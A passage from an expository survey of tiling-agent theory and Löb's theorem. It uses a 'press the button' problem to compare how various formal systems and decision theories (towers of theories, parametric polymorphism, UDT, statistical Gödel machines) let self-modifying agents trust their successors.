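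*The philanthropist's paradox* gives another finite case. A donor cares only about people alive when the decision is made, and the money doubles every 50 years. Investing for 50 years looks better than giving now, since many of these people will still be alive to benefit. But 50 years later a new set of people is alive, and the same reasoning favours investing again. The trust may pay out only at the end of the universe, when everyone the original donor cared about is long dead. The donor could foresee this and set a legally binding payout date, but whoever has to obey it in 50 years would want to wait. This differs from the button case, where all the agents want the same thing, because the goal here changes with each decision.

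For the button, researchers can answer the charge of unfairness more directly by pointing out that people see at once that they should press now. If a formal agent misses this, the formalism has left out something about how people reason, and one might want to know what is missing before trusting such an agent with anything else. This reply is weaker for the wine, because people don't see at once which day to choose, though they do see that never opening the bottle is a mistake.

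Requiring every agent to have continuous utilities would rule out endless delay, but it has the same drawback as discounting. Under any continuous utility, even one without a fixed discount rate, a long enough good future is almost as good as an endless one. For example, suppose that a flourishing civilisation that lasts t years is worth t/(t+1), and one that lasts forever is worth 1. A million years are then worth about 0.999999, so an agent with this utility would accept certain extinction after a million years to avoid a two-in-a-million risk of extinction today. Someone who thinks that an endless future is better than every finite one by more than some fixed amount has to reject continuity and find another way to rule out endless delay.

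## What each way round Löb's theorem gives up

Discounting and other continuous utilities rule out endless delay by changing what the agent wants. Repairs to the logic leave the goal alone and give up something else. Ideally, a designer would have all of the following:

- The line of successors has no end.
- Each theory trusts the next about Σ1 sentences, and has this trust as an axiom.
- Every theory is sound.
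- One formula defines the whole chain of theories.
- The goal is indifferent to time, like "someone presses the button".

No system can have all five. An endless chain with one defining formula and axioms of Σ1 trust proves a false sentence about button agents, even if nobody builds such agents. The conflict therefore arises whatever the goal is, but only some goals give the designer a reason to want trust in Σ1 sentences. For a safety goal, trust in Π1 sentences is enough, and an endless chain of sound theories can provide it.

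| System | What it gives up | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|
| One theory that trusts itself | Soundness, and even consistency | The agents can put it off forever |
| PA or ZFC for every agent | Trust | The first agent presses |
| Herreshoff's waterfall | Soundness | Nobody presses |
| Fallenstein's chain of sound theories | Trust in Σ1 sentences | Someone presses |
| Σ1-sound theories with ever longer proofs of trust | Trust as an axiom | Someone presses |
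| Chains along Harrison's orderings | A defining formula | No program can run the chain |
| Deadlines and discounting | Indifference to time | Someone presses |
| Christiano's function P | Soundness, in the form of countable additivity | Nobody presses |
| Reflective oracles | Any guarantee that beliefs about a later press are true | It depends on the oracle |
| Logical inductors | True beliefs about a later press | Only finitely many agents press, perhaps none |
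| Probability intervals | Trust | The first agent presses |

The agents discussed so far that wait forever all have strong trust and a false belief about their successors. The remaining ways round Löb's theorem differ more from one another, and one of them leads to endless waiting without any false theorem.

### Towers that run out of trust

The simplest way to keep trust and soundness is to let the chain end, as in the tower that allows only seven rewrites. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T_0 is ZFC and each T_{n+1} adds the soundness schema for T_n. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC.

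Suppose that agents 0 to 7 use T_7 down to T_0, that all later agents also use T_0, and that each agent presses the button unless its theory proves that a later one will:

1. From agent 7 on, everybody uses ZFC, so everybody presses, by Gödel's theorem.
2. Agent 6 uses T_1, which proves that ZFC is consistent. It can therefore prove that agent 7 will press, and it waits.
3. Agent 5 trusts T_1. Either agent 6 presses, or T_1 correctly proves that someone later will, so agent 5 waits. The same goes for agents 0 to 4.

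The button gets pressed at step 7. The tower works like a deadline but doesn't change the goal, so if the button jams then, agent 8 will try again.

The drawback is that every handover uses up a level, even a handover to an exact copy. Fallenstein illustrated this with a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a 2012 post. A player starts with a score of 1. In each round, an opponent shows it a program, and the player can take its winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double its score. If it doubles, the program it was shown makes the next decision. A program is safe if no chain of doublings starting with it leads to self-destruction. A player that uses a theory seven levels above PA accepts the corresponding player at level 6, but if the opponent shows it its own code, it has to stop and take its winnings. Even with the most helpful opponent, the score can therefore double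 only a fixed number of times.

### One theory for every level

Fallenstein avoids the countdown with parametric polymorphism, named after the programming technique of writing one piece of code that works for many types of data. A single theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified number, so it can stand for every level of the tower. Fallenstein's first proof had a mistake, and *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* introduces a replacement.

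In a simple form of the idea, the theory T_κ consists of PA plus the following axiom for every formula φ, which may mention κ:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ, x), then φ(κ − 1, x), for every number x.

The theory may thus trust its own theorems if it lowers κ by one each time. We can show that all its theorems are true, whichever ordinary number κ stands for:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. All theorems are therefore true for κ = 0.
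2. Suppose that all theorems are true when κ is n. For κ = n + 1, each axiom says that if T_κ proves φ(κ, x), then φ(n, x) holds. By assumption, it does.
3. So the axioms are true for κ = n + 1, and so are all the theorems that follow from them.

Löb's theorem causes no contradiction here. T_κ would prove its own consistency if it could prove κ > 0, but it can't prove κ > 0 because its theorems must also be true when κ is 0.

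For a safety goal, this is enough. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T_κ proves that the world will survive the κ steps after it. The agent wants to hand over to an exact copy of itself:

1. Whatever the copy does, T_κ proves that the world will survive the κ steps after that action.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that the world will survive κ − 1 steps after it.
3. The handover takes one step, which the agent can check directly. The world therefore survives κ steps in total.
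4. If κ is 0, there are no steps to survive and nothing to prove.

T_κ can carry out this argument, so the agent approves its copy. The conclusion holds for every κ, so the world survives any number of steps. In Fallenstein's chain of sound theories, by contrast, an agent has to change its theory at every handover.

The theory is weak, however. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof, each new axiom becomes trivial, so T_κ proves a sentence that doesn't mention κ only if PA already proves it. Fallenstein's original theory was only one level of the tower stronger, and the post describes it as rather weak too.

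In the button problem, if the goal is simply that someone presses, the agents behave like agents that use PA, and all of them press. The natural alternative is "someone presses within κ steps". An agent could then wait only if T_κ proved that a later agent will press within κ steps. But κ is unknown, and the claim is false for κ = 0 because no later press comes in time, so T_κ doesn't prove it. The agent therefore presses now and can never delegate the task, even to a simple successor that it has worked out will press at the next step. In this respect it does worse than an agent that uses PA.

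Fallenstein also suggested adding the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on, and *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* discusses another variant in which the agent can prove κ > n for any n. No ordinary number satisfies all these axioms, but each proof uses only finitely many of them, so if we add them to T_κ, its theorems about ordinary arithmetic remain true. An agent can now wait for a successor that it knows will press in five steps, because κ > 5.

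The agent still can't trust a successor that has all the same axioms. The successor's proof may rely on κ > n for some n that the agent doesn't know in advance. To use the conclusion, the agent would have to know that κ − 1 > n, which it can prove for each particular n but not for all n at once. The agent can trust a successor that has only the axiom κ > 1,000. That successor can trust one with κ > 999, which can trust one with κ > 998, and so on. This is the finite tower again, except that the agent at the top can choose the tower's height.

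Another way round the theorem is to weaken the goal until an agent can prove it will be met. In the 2013 tiling draft, an agent need only show that the outcome will be either the default one or the goal. An agent that never acts always produces the default outcome, so an endless line of idle agents meets this criterion without ever pressing the button.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) revives the older idea of proving that the successor will have a proof, rather than that the proof's conclusion is true. In Payor's test case, someone either offers a program chocolate, which it should accept, or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. Every chain of successors must keep accepting the chocolate.

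Call a program good if every such chain that starts with it does so. A natural design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly if T proves that the successor is good. If T is sound, this program is good, but T can't prove it:

1. Suppose that T proves that the program is good. Then T proves, for every program Y, "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
2. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that Y isn't good.
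3. T therefore proves that it doesn't prove Y good. A theory that fails to prove something is consistent, so T has proved its own consistency and is inconsistent.

Under Payor's new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, *T proves* that the successor is good in this same sense. The program accepts only successors that T proves good, so it meets the new definition trivially, and it accepts itself. To conclude that every program will take the chocolate, we have to assume that T is sound, which the designers can do from outside but the program can't.

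Applied to the button, the same change does real damage. Say that agent i is on track if it presses the button or T proves that agent i+1 is on track. T can then reason as follows, whatever the agents do:

1. Suppose that T proves that every agent is on track.
2. Then, for each i, T proves that agent i+1 is on track.
3. By definition, agent i is therefore on track too, whether or not it presses.

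T has proved "if T proves that every agent is on track, then every agent is on track", so by Löb's theorem it proves that every agent is on track. If each agent waits whenever it has a proof that its successor is on track, they will all wait forever.

No step in this reasoning is false. T can be PA, which is sound, and every agent is on track in the defined sense. In the chocolate case, the designers' belief that T is sound lets them treat the program's proofs as a guarantee, because each program in the chain has to accept the chocolate itself. The same belief doesn't guarantee that the button gets pressed, because an agent can be on track even if nobody ever presses it.

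Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. Weaver adds a symbol for "assertible" to PA, and the resulting systems can prove that everything they prove is assertible. They can't also have the general axiom "if φ is assertible, then φ", because the two together would give them full self-trust. If agents may act on what is assertible, they can approve successors that use the same system. But we can define an agent as on track if it presses the button or if it is *assertible* that its successor is on track. The Löbian argument still works, since it needs only the principle that whatever the system proves is assertible. The designer would have to forbid such criteria for the button, and would then need some other reason to expect a press.

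Dan Willard instead weakened the arithmetic. He constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency, for suitable notions of proof. They escape Gödel's theorem because they are much weaker than PA, and in particular can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. An agent using such a theory would struggle to show that ordinary computations finish, which is a serious handicap if it has to check programs. Proving consistency is also not enough to show that the button will be pressed.

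### Recognising a copy

An agent can also accept a successor because the two have the same code. In the doubling game, a program can search for a proof that the next program is equivalent to itself, and double its score if it finds one. It doesn't need to assume anything about the reliability of the proofs its successor will find. A commenter on Fallenstein's post gave a version in which the method still works even though later programs have more computing time, so that the first program couldn't work out what most of its successors will do.

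Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that such designs treat changing oneself differently from acting on the world. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors could not give that copy the same special treatment. The method also doesn't help with a successor that reasons better, because that successor isn't equivalent to the agent.

Wei Dai replied that updateless decision theory (UDT) might already avoid the special case. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. One version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies by what would happen if all the agent's copies followed each one. This solves the button problem because never pressing is worth 0 and any policy that includes a press is worth 1, so the agent chooses a policy with a press.

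### Trust without proofs

Demski and colleagues prove that such agents tile, meaning that they never strictly prefer to modify themselves. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. For UDT 1.1, they assume only that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Any self-modifying policy then has an equivalent without self-modification that is worth just as much.

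They find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every decision at the start and no agent ever has to trust another's reasoning. Their main theorem is about UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time and may not know what it will choose elsewhere. It requires five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes exactly one other decision, and can't force a further self-modification.
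- It is worth the same as acting identically without the modification and then making the forced choice anyway.
- The agent expects the choice that comes out of its own search for the best option to be worth at least as much as the best choice it can now name.
- The agent is certain that the option that looks best at the other decision, taken alone, is also the best one in combination with its best ordinary action now.
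- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 everywhere.

Demski and colleagues derive from these assumptions that no self-modifying action is strictly better than the best ordinary one. The agent reasons about its decision procedure in general, as the Vingean principle requires, and needs no soundness schema. They concede that the assumption about the search for the best option is very strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

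A goal that doesn't depend on when the button is pressed seems to satisfy all five assumptions, but the button can still stay unpressed. Suppose the agent doesn't know what it will do at other steps and gives each of them an independent 1% chance of a press. Pressing now is worth 1. Waiting is also worth 1, because there are infinitely many other steps and the probability of a press in at least one of them is 1. UDT 1.0 allows either action, so an agent that breaks ties by waiting will wait at every step.

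The assumptions don't rule this out, because they compare the values of only one or two decisions at a time. If we fix any two decisions, infinitely many others remain, and the value is still 1. For example, if the agent waits now and modifies itself so that it is sure to press at step 10, the value is 1, which is no better than just waiting. The theorem therefore correctly concludes that the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, even though the change would get the button pressed.

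An agent that knew more about its own choices would avoid this failure, if its probabilities are countably additive:

1. Suppose that it waits at every step, and that it can work out its own expected values and how it breaks ties. Then, for each step, it is certain that it waits there.
2. By countable additivity, it is certain that nobody ever presses.
3. Waiting is then worth 0 and pressing is worth 1, so it presses, which contradicts line 1.

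The agent in the example escapes this argument only because it can't predict itself. Under the Vingean principle, a useful theory of trust has to allow for such ignorance. Demski and colleagues note that their proof uses nested expected values, and they suggest making this rigorous with Christiano's self-referential probabilities. Those probabilities violate countable additivity, so line 2 would no longer follow.

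With discounting, waiting would be worth less than pressing, so the two would not tie. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic versions of their theorem will need some limit on endless chains of self-modification, because an agent that learns from experience never observes in finite time how such a chain turns out.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax the strongest assumption. If the agent misjudges its future choices by at most ε, a self-modification can look better by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow during the proof. Under further conditions, the average error of an agent that learns from its rewards goes to zero over time. This kind of trust is more realistic, but it depends on rewards the agent observes. An agent that waits for an eventual press receives no reward that could correct it, and the one step at which it should have pressed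 hardly affects an average over all steps.

### Recent designs for self-improvement

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 take up self-improvement with more practical aims, and most limit either the period or the kind of goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows programs to use their own code, to show that no universal method can certify improvements. It avoids this problem by evaluating finitely many proposals within fixed bounds. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Such a limit supplies the missing base case, so these systems could pursue the goal of pressing the button within the period, but not the goal of pressing it at some time with no deadline.

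*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the endless series of rewrites and gives up certainty. The machine accepts a rewrite if a statistical test shows an improvement, and each test gets part of a total error budget. For example, if the first test has a 2.5% chance of error and the chance halves with each later test, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, however many rewrites there are. The guarantee applies to a specified objective that the machine can measure, if only noisily. An eventual press is not such an objective, so the machine would have to measure something else, such as how soon presses happen.

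Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying systems should have to supply a proof with every modification, and that progress in verification and language models makes this requirement worth reconsidering. If the checker and its theory stay fixed, the system doesn't have to prove the theory sound, because people can vouch for its soundness. But the system then can't justify replacing the checker with a better one.

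### How far the conflict is a theorem

For theories that extend PA, the conflict between the five conditions is a theorem. Separate theorems cover Christiano's P and logical inductors. No one has proved that every possible reasoner must give up truth, trust or the completion of its goal. So far, giving up one of the three is a pattern among the systems that people have tried.

A general theorem would first need a definition of trust that fits all of these approaches. The definition by Demski and colleagues is too weak to produce a conflict. Suppose every agent presses the button at once, knows that the others do too, and doesn't want to modify any of them. Then each agent trusts the others by this definition, all its beliefs are true, and the button gets pressed. The conflict arises when an agent leaves the task to its successor because of how the successor reasons, since the successor may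 do the same, and so on forever.

It is also unclear how much the results for formal theories matter for other reasoners. One reviewer thought MIRI's work assumed that robust reasoning in practice will resemble logical proof, so that obstacles to proofs are also obstacles for practical systems. In a reply that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI said the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. On that view, the theorems provide test cases, and someone who proposes a new kind of trust should check whether an agent with that trust could put off pressing the button forever.

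Among formal theories, the computable chain of Σ1-sound theories comes closest to avoiding the conflict. Its agents get the button pressed and their trust is real, but establishing it takes a lot of computation because the proofs get longer so quickly. The impossibility theorems don't settle whether some chain of this kind could let agents delegate useful work with the computation available to them.
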